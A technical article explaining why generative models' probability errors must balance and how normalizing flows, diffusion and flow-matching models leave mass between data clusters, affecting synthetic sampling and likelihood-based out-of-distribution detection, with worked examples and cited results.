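# Density misestimation in generative models and its consequences for out-of-distribution detection and synthetic sampling

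## Why the errors of a probability model must balance

A generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, is a statistical model that learns from a collection of data and can then produce new samples of the same kind. Many generative models can also assign a probability to an input they did not produce. No generative model reproduces the distribution of its data exactly. Each gives some inputs more probability than they have in reality and others less, an error called density misestimation.

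A model's overestimates and underestimates of probability are equal in total. Probabilities add up to one for both the data and the model, so probability missing from one region must turn up in another. In the regions with too much probability, people who generate synthetic data will get samples that the real process would almost never produce, and people who use the model to detect unfamiliar inputs may miss them.

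### Density, mass and modes

Let p be the true distribution of the data and q the distribution the model has learned. For continuous data, both are densities. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one. The probability mass of a region is the total probability inside it, which is roughly density times volume. Text is discrete, so each sequence has its own probability and sums replace integrals.

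A region's mass depends on its volume as well as its density, so a small enough region can have a very high density and almost no mass, and a large enough region can have a low density and most of the mass. Differences in volume become hard to picture in many dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and doubling every side of a box in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by a number with 925 digits.

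The support of a distribution is the region where it puts its probability. A mode is a region of concentrated probability, such as one cluster of the data. The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the density or probability that the model gives it, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Researchers have only a finite sample from p, except in experiments where they built p themselves.

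Four families of model come up again and again in this field:

- A normalizing flow turns simple noise, usually from a Gaussian (the bell curve, in as many dimensions as the data), into data by an invertible map. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain how the density follows from the map. Where the map stretches a small neighbourhood, the same mass fills more volume and the density falls; where the map contracts the neighbourhood, the density rises.
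- A variational autoencoder has a decoder that turns a short random code into data and an encoder that goes the other way. Its training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because the log-likelihood itself is too expensive to compute.
- An autoregressive model treats the input as a sequence and multiplies together the probability of each element given the elements before it. Most language models work like this.
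- A diffusion model learns from data to which its designers have added noise in gradually increasing amounts. As *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) sets out, a network approximates the score function, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, and generation runs the noising process backwards by following that gradient.

### Detection by threshold

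Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the training distribution. A chest X-ray classifier will return a diagnosis even for a photograph of a dog, so a hospital would want to detect the photograph first. One remedy is to train a density model alongside the classifier and withhold the diagnosis when the model assigns the input too low a density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes this idea, which dates from the 1990s. The paper is better known for finding that a model can assign higher likelihood to inputs from another dataset than to its own training data, which is called the likelihood paradox.

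The simplest detector flags every input whose log-likelihood is below a threshold the operator picks. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags. A higher threshold raises both rates, so a single pair of rates does not describe a detector well. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives the usual summary, the AUROC, which is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate for all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random in-distribution input as more normal than a random OOD one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is almost completely reversed.

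The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can still be 1 when the densities are wrong by large factors, as long as the errors don't change that order.

### The balance identity

Both distributions have a total mass of one, so subtracting one total from the other gives

∫ (q(x) − p(x)) dx = 0.

Now split the space of inputs in two. Let A be the region where q is greater than p, and let B be everything else. The contributions of A and B to the integral must cancel:

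∫ over A of (q − p) dx = ∫ over B of (p − q) dx.

The left side is the mass the model overestimates, and the right side is the mass it underestimates. The argument does not depend on the architecture, the number of dimensions or how good the model is.

Both sides equal the total variation distance between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. A is the event with the largest difference. Removing the points where q is below p from any other event can only widen the difference in favour of q, and so can adding the points of A that the event lacks. Shantanam (2010), in *Markov Chain Fundamentals (Contd.)*, draws the result as two overlapping curves, with a plus where one curve is higher and a minus where the other is. The plus and minus areas are equal, so each is half of the total area between the curves.

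The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is the smallest share of the model's samples that one would have to replace to turn them into samples from p.

### What the identity leaves open

The identity determines how much excess mass there is, but not where it lies. Suppose the data are half cats and half dogs, and the model produces 70% cats. The excess on cats and the deficit on dogs are each 20% of the total mass, yet every sample can still be a realistic cat or dog. The excess can also lie between the clusters or far from all of them. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that a model may represent separate modes as one roughly continuous region, leaving some density in the empty space between them. In a normalizing flow, this can appear as a density filament, a thin strip of model probability that connects two modes.

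The identity also does not determine the height of the density, which detection depends on. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a finite number of possible inputs. The data distribution gives each of a million inputs a probability of one in a million. A model moves 1% of that mass to 10,000 inputs that never occur in the data, spreading it evenly. Each of those 10,000 now has a probability of one in a million, while each genuine input has 0.99 in a million. A detector that uses this model ranks every false input as more normal than every genuine one, so its AUROC is 0, even though 99% of the model's samples are genuine.

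The effect is more extreme when the misplaced mass is spread over fewer inputs. If the same 1% of the mass went to just 100 false inputs, each would be about a hundred times as probable as a genuine one, but still only 1% of the model's samples would be false.

Finally, the argument needs a q that integrates to one, and many detection scores do not come from such a q. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) describes two. One takes the average log-likelihood over several independently trained models and subtracts the variance between the models. The other ranks the likelihood of a new input among those of the training data and treats an extreme rank at either end as suspicious. Such scores can be too high on all inputs at once because they have no fixed total. A variational autoencoder's lower bound on the log-likelihood is a borderline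 case. Its exponential never exceeds q, so it integrates to at most one, and a low value may reflect a loose bound rather than probability mass placed elsewhere.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The way a model learns has some bearing on where the excess goes. Most of the models above learn by maximum likelihood, or by something close to it: the training procedure adjusts q until the average log-likelihood of the data is as high as possible. As *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) spells out for flows, this is the same as minimizing the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

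KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) dx,

because the part of the integral that involves only p does not change during training.

The weight p(x) in front of the logarithm makes this measure asymmetric. If the data have mass where q is close to zero, the ratio p/q becomes very large, and so does the divergence. Where p is zero, the integrand is zero whatever the value of q. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the objective does not penalize model probability where the data have none, and that models therefore assign probability to those regions.

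"No penalty" is a little too strong, and the balance identity is the reason. Mass off the support must come from somewhere, and *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) points out that it comes out of the likelihood of the training data. The price is easy to work out. Suppose a share e of the model's mass lies off the support of p and the remainder has exactly the right shape. Then q equals (1 − e)p wherever the data have mass, the ratio p/q is 1/(1 − e) at each of those points, and

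KL(p‖q) = −log(1 − e).

The penalty is about 0.01 nats for e = 1%, 0.105 for e = 10%, and 0.69 for e = 50%. These are tiny penalties, and they are the same whether the stray mass is right next to the data or far from them.

The change is tiny in bits per dimension, the unit that researchers use for images, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image. Song and colleagues report 3.48 bits per dimension for a flow on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs. Moving half of all the mass off the support raises the negative log-likelihood by exactly one bit per image, or 0.0003 bits per dimension. Half of the samples would be wrong, but the score would still be 3.48 to two decimal places. Anyone who looked at the samples would notice, though they might not if only 1% were wrong. As Song and colleagues observe, the entropy of p is unknown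 for real images, so researchers cannot tell from the likelihood alone whether the divergence is close to zero.

The reverse KL divergence swaps the roles of the two distributions:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ) dx.

The reverse divergence weights errors by the model's own probability. It is infinite if the model puts any mass outside the support of p, but missing a mode adds little to it. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on training fast video generators to imitate slower ones, gives the exact value for a mixture of components that do not overlap. A model that reproduces only one component, of weight w, has a reverse divergence of −log w. Dropping one of two equal modes therefore gives a reverse divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the forward divergence would be infinite. According to Papamakarios and colleagues, the forward divergence suits problems with samples from p but no formula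 for its density, as is normal with images and text. The reverse divergence suits problems with a formula, possibly up to an unknown constant, and no samples.

Researchers call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, but one can read too much into these labels. Matsumoto, Prada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* that if the family of models contains p, both divergences are minimized at q = p, so the direction matters only when the family is too restricted to contain p. Zhang and colleagues give a shortage of data as another reason why maximum likelihood tends to produce distributions that are too spread out.

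### Two clusters and one Gaussian

Song and colleagues illustrate the restricted case with a very small example. The data lie on a line in two equal Gaussian clusters, centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1. The model is a single Gaussian.

Maximum likelihood gives a single Gaussian the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0. The variance is the squared distance of each cluster's center from the mean plus the variance within a cluster, 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so the standard deviation is about 1.005. The best-fitting Gaussian is therefore a broad hump that peaks in the middle of the empty gap between the clusters.

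At 0, the model's density q is about 0.40 and p is about 10⁻²¹, so q is too high by a factor of more than 10²⁰. At the centres of the clusters, q is about 0.24 and p is about 2, so q is too low by a factor of about 8. Although these ratios are very different, the errors balance exactly in probability mass. The model assigns 0.76 too little probability in and around the clusters and 0.76 too much elsewhere, with 0.55 of the excess in the gap and 0.21 beyond the clusters on the outer sides.

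A Gaussian that covers only the right-hand cluster makes a useful comparison:

| | One broad Gaussian | Right-hand cluster only |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 1.61 | 99.3 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 18.2 | 0.69 |
| Total variation distance | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Share of samples within 0.7 of zero | 51% | 0.14% |

The broad Gaussian has a much higher likelihood, even though the narrow one is closer to the data in total variation and produces only realistic samples. The narrow Gaussian also has excess mass, equal to half of the total, but all of it lies on a cluster that exists in the data.

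The broad Gaussian is a bad sampler because about 51% of its samples fall within 0.7 of zero, where only 0.14% of the data lie.

How well a detector works depends on where the outliers are. A threshold that accepts 95% of the data accepts everything within about 1.16 of zero, including the gap between the clusters. If the outliers are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, as in a related example by Song and colleagues, the AUROC is 0 to six decimal places. Fewer than one data point in three million lies in that range, so practically every outlier gets a higher likelihood than practically every data point. The same threshold rejects outliers at 3 or −3. The model overestimates the density there too, by an enormous factor, but its density is still lower there than at the clusters.

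A different score can fix the detector without changing the model. Song and colleagues describe a rank test that treats both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods as suspicious. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it accepts only points between about 0.80 and 1.20 from zero on either side, so it rejects the gap. However, Song and colleagues also found that the test did no better than guessing on some pairs of image datasets.

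### Smoothing lowers peaks and fills valleys

Fitting one Gaussian to two clusters that far apart is an extreme example, and nobody would do it after looking at a plot. A milder version of the same error appears in kernel density estimation, which makes no assumption about the number of clusters. This method puts a small bump, the kernel, on every data point and averages the bumps. The bandwidth h sets their width.

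Averaged over all the datasets that p might have produced, the estimate at a point x is a weighted average of p in the neighbourhood of x. How that average differs from p(x) follows from a Taylor expansion. At a distance hz from x, the density is approximately

p(x − hz) ≈ p(x) − hz p′(x) + ½ h²z² p″(x).

The kernel is symmetric, so the middle term averages to zero. For a kernel with variance one, such as the standard Gaussian, the last term averages to ½ h² p″(x), where h is the bandwidth. This is the bias. At a peak the curve bends downwards, so p″ is negative and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high in valleys and tails, where the curve bends upwards (García-Portugués, lecture notes, *Asymptotic properties*). In several dimensions, the sum of the second derivatives along all the axes replaces p″ (Chen, 2017, *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*).

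The balance identity also holds for this formula. The integral of p″ over the whole line is zero because the slope of p is zero at both ends, so smoothing moves probability from the peaks to the valleys and tails without changing the total.

The formula is accurate only when the bandwidth is small compared with the clusters. For the two-cluster data and a Gaussian kernel, the average estimate can be calculated exactly for any bandwidth h. It consists of the same two clusters, each with variance 0.01 + h², which gives the following figures.

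| Bandwidth h | Density at a cluster centre | Density at 0 | Share of samples within 0.7 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (p itself) | 1.99 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.0085 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 34% |

In the row for h = 0.5, the estimate is a poor sampler but a nearly perfect detector. It puts 28% of its samples close to the middle of the gap, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the data accepts only points whose distance from zero is between about 0.80 and 1.20. This is because the smoothing has flattened the two peaks without changing which points rank highest. The example from Zhang and colleagues showed the reverse, with 99% of the samples good and a detector that failed completely. At h = 1 the two peaks have merged into one, the middle of the gap has a higher density than the clusters, and the detector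 fails as well.

When the bandwidth h is too small, Chen notes, the estimate breaks up into wiggles. The errors still balance, but the excess now sits on the individual training points and the shortage lies between them, inside the clusters. The optimal bandwidth shrinks as the dataset grows, though very slowly in high dimensions. In Chen's formula it is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)) for n data points in d dimensions, so halving it takes 32 times as much data in one dimension and about 16,000 times as much in ten. Neural networks are not kernel estimators, and they do much better than this rate suggests by exploiting structure in the data. But they still have to generalize from a finite sample, so they must put some of their probability mass where no training point lies.

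## Normalizing flows fitted to separate clusters

When the data form separate clusters, a normalizing flow puts some of this mass into the gaps between them. To see why, let b be the density of the base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and let f be the invertible map that turns a noise vector z into an input x = f(z). The density of the model is

q(x) = b(z) / |det J(z)|,

where J(z), the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at z. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f multiplies volume near z. A flow can therefore empty a region only by spreading a small amount of noise very thinly over it.

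### Why one blob cannot split in two

In one dimension, a continuous invertible map either always rises or always falls, and its Jacobian is its slope. For the two clusters from the previous section, centred at −1 and 1 with standard deviation 0.1, a rising map sends the lower half of the noise to the left cluster and the upper half to the right one, stretching the noise near zero across the gap. For an exact fit, the slope at z = 0 must be b(0)/p(0), which is 0.40 divided by 7.7 × 10⁻²², or about 5 × 10²⁰. The slope at the centre of a cluster is 0.16.

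No trained flow has a slope of 10²⁰. If the slope never exceeds 100, the noise that maps to the interval from −0.7 to 0.7 occupies an interval at least 1.4/100 = 0.014 long. If the flow also gives both clusters the same weight, at least 0.56% of its samples fall between −0.7 and 0.7, compared with 0.14% of the data. With a maximum slope of 10, the share would be at least 5.6%.

In two or more dimensions, a straight line connects any noise vector that the flow sends to the first cluster with any that it sends to the second. The flow turns this line into an unbroken curve between the clusters. The Gaussian has positive density along the whole line, so the model has positive density along the whole curve. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (Stimper, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2022) includes a figure of a Real NVP fitted to a distribution with separate modes. Real NVP is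 a common type of flow in which each layer rescales and shifts some of the coordinates by amounts that depend on the others. The fitted density covers the modes, but a thin filament joins them.

Topology forbids a flow from separating the modes only if the data have no density at all in the gap, though people often leave out this condition. Baruah (2025) points out in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* that a Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians both have the whole plane as their support, so an exact fit is possible in principle. The fit is difficult because of how much the flow has to stretch the Gaussian.

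### How much stretching a good fit needs

Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2020), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, proved a theorem about this. They measure the stretching by the bi-Lipschitz constant of f, which is the smallest number M ≥ 1 such that

‖z − z′‖ / M ≤ ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ M ‖z − z′‖

for all pairs of noise vectors. The constant is large if f greatly stretches or greatly shrinks some distance. Now suppose that the supports of the base and the data differ in topology, for example because one is in one piece and the other in two. The theorem states that a sequence of maps can bring q arbitrarily close to p only if their bi-Lipschitz constants grow without bound. This holds whatever the training objective. A corollary covers data that have a little density everywhere but are close to a distribution in two pieces.

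The theorem is most restrictive for residual flows, which cap how much each layer can stretch distances to keep the layer invertible. Each layer contains a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, a number below one, so a stack of k layers can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 1/(1 − κ)ᵏ. In plots by Cornish and colleagues, a residual flow with 10 layers places probability mass outside the data. One with 100 layers does better but takes much more computation to run.

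Most other flows have no fixed cap on their bi-Lipschitz constant, so the theorem does not prevent them from approximating the data distribution arbitrarily well. However, a map with a very large constant is hard to invert in floating-point arithmetic, and a flow has to invert its map to compute the density of an input, so a flow that separates the modes very well may return unreliable densities.

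The theorem gives no rate, so it does not say how bad the fit must be for a given amount of stretching. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, derived a bound that does. It applies to any model that turns Gaussian noise into data by a map with Lipschitz constant L, even if the map is not invertible. If the data lie in two equal parts a distance D apart, then

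TV(p, q) ≥ Φ(D/2L) − ½,

where TV is the total variation distance and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. With D = 10 and L = 5, the right side is Φ(1) − ½, so the model misplaces at least 34% of its mass. With L = 50, it misplaces at least 4%.

The bound comes from a geometric argument. Two noise vectors that end up in different parts must be at least D/L apart, because f cannot stretch a shorter distance to D. A band of noise at least this wide therefore separates the vectors that go to one part from those that go to the other, and f maps everything in the band outside both. For L = 5 the band is two standard deviations wide. The published bound is a little loose. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that a flat boundary divides a Gaussian in given proportions with the least probability near the boundary. Applied to the full width of the band, it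 gives at least 48% for L = 5 and 8% for L = 50.

The misplaced mass does not all have to lie in the gap. A model that leaves out one of the two parts misplaces 50% of its mass but puts none of it in the gap. But a model with L = 5 that gives the parts equal weight must put at least 68% of its samples outside both.

When L is large, the bound is close to D/(5L), so ten times as much stretching allows a tenth of the error. For D = 10, an error of 1% requires a Lipschitz constant of about 200 or more. An exact fit requires far more. For two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ, Salmona and colleagues show that L must be at least

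σ exp(D² / 8σ²).

This is about 7σ for clusters four standard deviations apart and 270,000σ for clusters ten standard deviations apart. For the clusters at −1 and 1, it is 5 × 10²⁰, as before. A flow can therefore move most of the mass out of the gap with moderate stretching, but it cannot remove the rest.

### When a filament fools a detector

Whether the remaining mass matters to a detector depends on its density. For two equal, round Gaussian clusters in the plane with standard deviation σ = 0.1 and centres 2 apart, the density at each centre is 1/(4πσ²), or about 8. For a round Gaussian in the plane, the share of points whose density is below a fraction α of the peak is exactly α. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore lies at 5% of the peak density, or about 0.40.

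Suppose the model also spreads a mass m evenly over a filament between the clusters, 1.5 long and 0.05 wide. The filament's area is 0.075, so its density is m/0.075, which reaches the detector's threshold of 0.40 when m is about 3%. The detector flags every input in the filament if m is below that value and none if m is above it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold drops to 0.08, and inputs in the filament pass once m reaches about 0.6%.

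The failure barely lowers the AUROC. For outliers spread evenly over a filament with 3% of the mass, the AUROC is still 0.95, because 95% of the data have a higher density than the filament. It falls to 0.5 only when the filament holds 23% of the mass.

A narrower filament needs less mass to pass the 5% threshold. If it is 0.01 wide instead of 0.05, it needs only 0.6% of the mass, and someone who looks at a few hundred samples could easily miss it.

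The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. Suppose that the clusters are round Gaussians in 100 dimensions, again with standard deviation 0.1 and centres 2 apart, and that the filament has the same cross-section as the clusters. The log-likelihood of genuine inputs now has a standard deviation of about 7 nats, so a threshold that rejects 5% of them has to lie about 12 nats below the average. If the filament holds 7 millionths of the model's mass, half of the inputs from it pass this threshold. In the plane, a filament with the same cross-section as the clusters would need to hold about 16% of the mass for half of its inputs to pass. In either case, a detector that used the exact density p would reject practically everything in the middle of the gap.

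### Repairs to the base distribution

One remedy is to start from noise that is already in several clusters, so the flow does not have to separate them. Baruah tested this on a distribution with three Gaussian modes in the plane, using a Real NVP whose base was a mixture of one, two or three Gaussians.

| Gaussians in the base | KL divergence (nats) | Sliced Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.129 |
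| 2 | 0.022 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.095 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the model's mass would have to move to match the target. The sliced version averages this distance over many one-dimensional projections. It is more sensitive to bridges than the KL divergence, because mass in the middle of a gap must move far to reach a cluster.

The bridges almost disappear when the base has three Gaussians. With two, the KL divergence improves but the Wasserstein distance more than doubles. Baruah attributes this to one of the two Gaussians having to cover two modes, which leaves mass between them. The final training loss was almost identical for all three models, which is consistent with the small penalties calculated in the previous section. A forward KL divergence of 0.036 nats allows at most 3.5% of the mass to lie outside the data.

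A mixture base therefore works well if the number of modes is known. For real data it usually isn't, and Baruah did not test a base with more Gaussians than modes. Schölkopf and colleagues also found that a mixture base was unstable to train on a molecule.

Their own remedy, learned accept/reject resampling, does not require the number of modes. A small network assigns each noise vector z an acceptance probability a(z). The sampler draws z from a Gaussian, keeps it with probability a(z), and otherwise draws again. The density of the base becomes

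b(z) = g(z) a(z) / Z,

where g is the Gaussian density and Z is the average acceptance probability. If a(z) is close to zero for the noise that would land between the modes, the gap is nearly empty without any extreme stretching. The network can also cut holes, so the base can take the shape of a ring.

Schölkopf and colleagues compared a plain Gaussian, a mixture of ten Gaussians and a resampled Gaussian on three targets in the plane. They report these KL divergences:

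| Target | Flow | Gaussian | Mixture | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | Real NVP | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Two moons | Residual | 1.82 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Eight Gaussians | Real NVP | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Eight Gaussians | Residual | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Two rings | Real NVP | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Two rings | Residual | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |

The resampled base is the best in every row, but the absolute values are hard to believe. A forward divergence of 10.4 nats would mean that the model's density at a typical data point is too low by a factor of about 30,000, yet the plots show two clean rings. The paper gives the target densities only up to a constant and does not explain how the divergences were estimated. If the calculation left out the constant, all values for the same target are off by the same amount. Differences between models on the same target would then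 still be meaningful, but ratios and comparisons between targets would not.

On the eight Gaussians, the resampled base improves Real NVP by 0.047 nats. If all of this improvement comes from reducing stray mass, about 5% of the model's mass has moved back onto the data. Changing the type of flow helps about as much, since a residual flow with a plain Gaussian base scores 0.045, almost the same as Real NVP with the resampled base. On the rings, the mixture base helps Real NVP very little, and the plots still show defects, presumably because none of the mixture's Gaussians has a hole.

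Resampling has several drawbacks. Z has no formula, so it has to be estimated from random draws, which makes the density inexact. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so for images Schölkopf and colleagues split the base into blocks of fewer than 100 dimensions. Rejected draws also slow sampling, so if the first 99 draws are rejected, the team accepts the hundredth whatever its acceptance probability. If 10% of draws pass on average, only about 0.003% of samples are accepted this way.

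The benefit for images was small. On CIFAR-10, resampling lowered the score of the smallest version of Glow, a flow for images, from 3.403 to 3.399 bits per dimension, a gain of about 12 bits per image. The largest version went from 3.283 to 3.282, which is within the error. Removing the probability mass from filaments that held half of the model's total would gain only one bit per image, so most of the smallest version's improvement must have come from a better fit elsewhere.

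### Repairs to the map and the sampler

Continuously indexed flows, which Cornish and colleagues introduced, keep the simple base but replace the single map f with a family of maps f(z; u). The index u is drawn from a distribution that depends on z. In the basic version, u determines how z is scaled and shifted before the main map. The same noise vector can therefore end up in either of two clusters, and noise that one map would send into the gap between them can go elsewhere. Such a model can learn the support of the data exactly, whatever its topology, without any of its maps having an infinite bi-Lipschitz constant. In Cornish and colleagues' experiments, a ten-layer residual flow with this addition outperformed an ordinary 100-layer one.

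The density can no longer be computed exactly. It is an integral over all values of u that has no closed formula, so training maximizes a lower bound, as in a variational autoencoder. This is a drawback for detection but matters little if only samples are needed.

Schölkopf and colleagues compared both repairs with an ordinary flow on four tabular datasets. The resampled base had the highest log-likelihood on two of them. On the third, the two repairs performed about equally well, and both did better than the ordinary flow. Neither repair made a difference on the fourth.

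One can also leave the trained flow unchanged and change only how one draws samples. Langevin dynamics is a random walk that repeatedly takes a small step up the gradient of a log-density and adds noise. After enough steps, its positions follow that density. Running the walk in the latent space, on z instead of x, makes it easier to move between modes, because the regions of the Gaussian that map to different modes lie close together.

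The result depends on which density the random walk follows. The flow's own density, correctly transformed into latent space, is the Gaussian, so following it brings the filaments back. If the walk instead treats q(f(z)) as if it were a density over z, it avoids latent points where the flow stretches space strongly, including those mapped into the gaps between clusters, but it also distorts the density inside the clusters. Salmona and colleagues mention a simpler method based on the same idea for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from data. This method rejects samples where the generator's Jacobian is large. Methods of this kind do not improve a detector, because they leave q unchanged. A random walk also needs many steps for each sample.

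### Flow matching

Flow matching is a newer way to build a flow. A network learns a velocity for every position and every time t between 0 and 1, and the sampler turns a noise vector into a sample by moving it along these velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. Each training step draws a noise vector z and a data point x, picks the point (1 − t)z + tx on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict x − z there.

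Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) claim in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* that flow matching has the same problem as older flows, because a continuous flow cannot split a Gaussian into two disconnected parts. They write that such models "invariably" create bridges of probability mass between the modes.

The mathematics carries over to diffusion and flow matching. *MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that under standard conditions the map from noise to data has a bi-Lipschitz constant of at most e^Λ, where Λ is roughly the Lipschitz constant of the velocity integrated over time. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for robot controllers that learn from demonstrations, whether they use diffusion or flow matching. To cover many separate modes, a controller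 must either switch sharply between modes as the noise changes or generate some actions that lie between modes, outside the data. If the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, an action between the two could steer the robot straight into it.

However, the exponential allows a lot of stretching. A Λ of 4 permits a factor of about 50, and a Λ of 48 permits the factor of 5 × 10²⁰ needed to fit the clusters at −1 and 1 exactly. This may be why Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models could fit separate modes with a fairly smooth score network. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the bridges in a flow-matching model are large enough to matter.

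The experiments by Guilhoto and colleagues do not settle this. They compared flow matching with mixture density networks, which output the weights, means and widths of a Gaussian mixture and so do not need to stretch a base distribution. In one task, the models had to infer x from a noisy measurement of x/2 + 0.7 sin(5x), which several values of x can explain equally well. The plots show that flow matching put too much density between these values, even with 10,000 training examples, but the paper does not measure how much probability mass was there.

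Flow matching did not have consistently worse test scores either. With 50 examples, its negative log-likelihood was 16.7, against 2.7 for the mixture network, where lower is better. With 10,000 examples, flow matching was slightly ahead, at −0.049 against −0.040. When both methods used a smaller network, the mixture network scored better at 10,000 examples, with −0.043 against 0.003. In a second task, predicting the path of an unstable system, flow matching was far worse with 50 examples and better with 200. These scores are useful evidence about how much data each method needs, but provide little evidence about bridges, which barely affect the likelihood.

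By contrast, Polanska and McEwen (2026), in *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors*, trained a flow matching model that starts from a single Gaussian on five clusters in 20 dimensions. The clusters had a standard deviation of about 0.1, and their centres were typically about 7 apart. The paper's plots show all five clusters clearly separated. They used the flow to estimate the marginal likelihood (the probability that a statistical model gives to the observed data), and their estimates agreed with the exact answer.

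That test is sensitive to errors inside the clusters but not to stray mass in the gaps. The estimate is an average over samples from the true distribution, and almost none of them lie in a gap, so 1% of stray mass would change it by only about 1%. Polanska and McEwen also narrowed the base slightly after training to keep the flow's density inside the clusters. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) also reports a clean separation of eight Gaussians on a circle, but supports this only with a plot.

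Guilhoto and colleagues are therefore right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect is still unknown. It would be easy to measure on these toy problems by drawing a million samples and counting how many land in the gaps between clusters. Neither they nor Polanska and McEwen report such a count.

Ma and colleagues explain where errors are most likely, though they do not measure the gap mass either. In an ideal flow, each mode has its own zone of noise, whose Gaussian probability equals the mode's weight. A trained flow deviates from this ideal because data, network capacity and the number of integration steps are limited. Noise vectors near the border between two zones are the most vulnerable, since even a small error can send them to the wrong mode. The proposed remedy, which resembles a mixture base, starts each type of robot behaviour from its own Gaussian and moves the Gaussians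 apart only at the points where the behaviours diverge. Training such a model requires a behaviour label for every demonstration.

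## Image models that rate another dataset as more likely

A filament between two clusters usually has a lower density than the clusters, so a detector still ranks most outliers below most data. With photographs, this ranking can reverse, and a model can give almost every image from an unfamiliar dataset a higher likelihood than almost every image from the dataset it was trained on. Experiments from 2018 made this likelihood paradox widely known.

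*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* tests small versions of Glow trained on either Fashion-MNIST (grey 28-by-28 pictures of clothes) or CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). The models also scored images from two datasets they were not trained on, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the scores on test images in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

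| Images scored | Glow trained on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

The CIFAR-10 model needs 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions, this is about 3,300 bits per image, so the density at a house number is typically about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. Overfitting cannot explain this, because house numbers also need fewer bits than the training images, which need 3.386 bits per dimension.

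The same pattern appeared in models trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) and ImageNet (a large and varied collection of photographs). It also appeared in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows changed almost nothing, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN images had the higher likelihood throughout. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

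Later models behave similarly. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers, and 0.064 for a diffusion model.

### Why a bridge between modes is an unlikely cause

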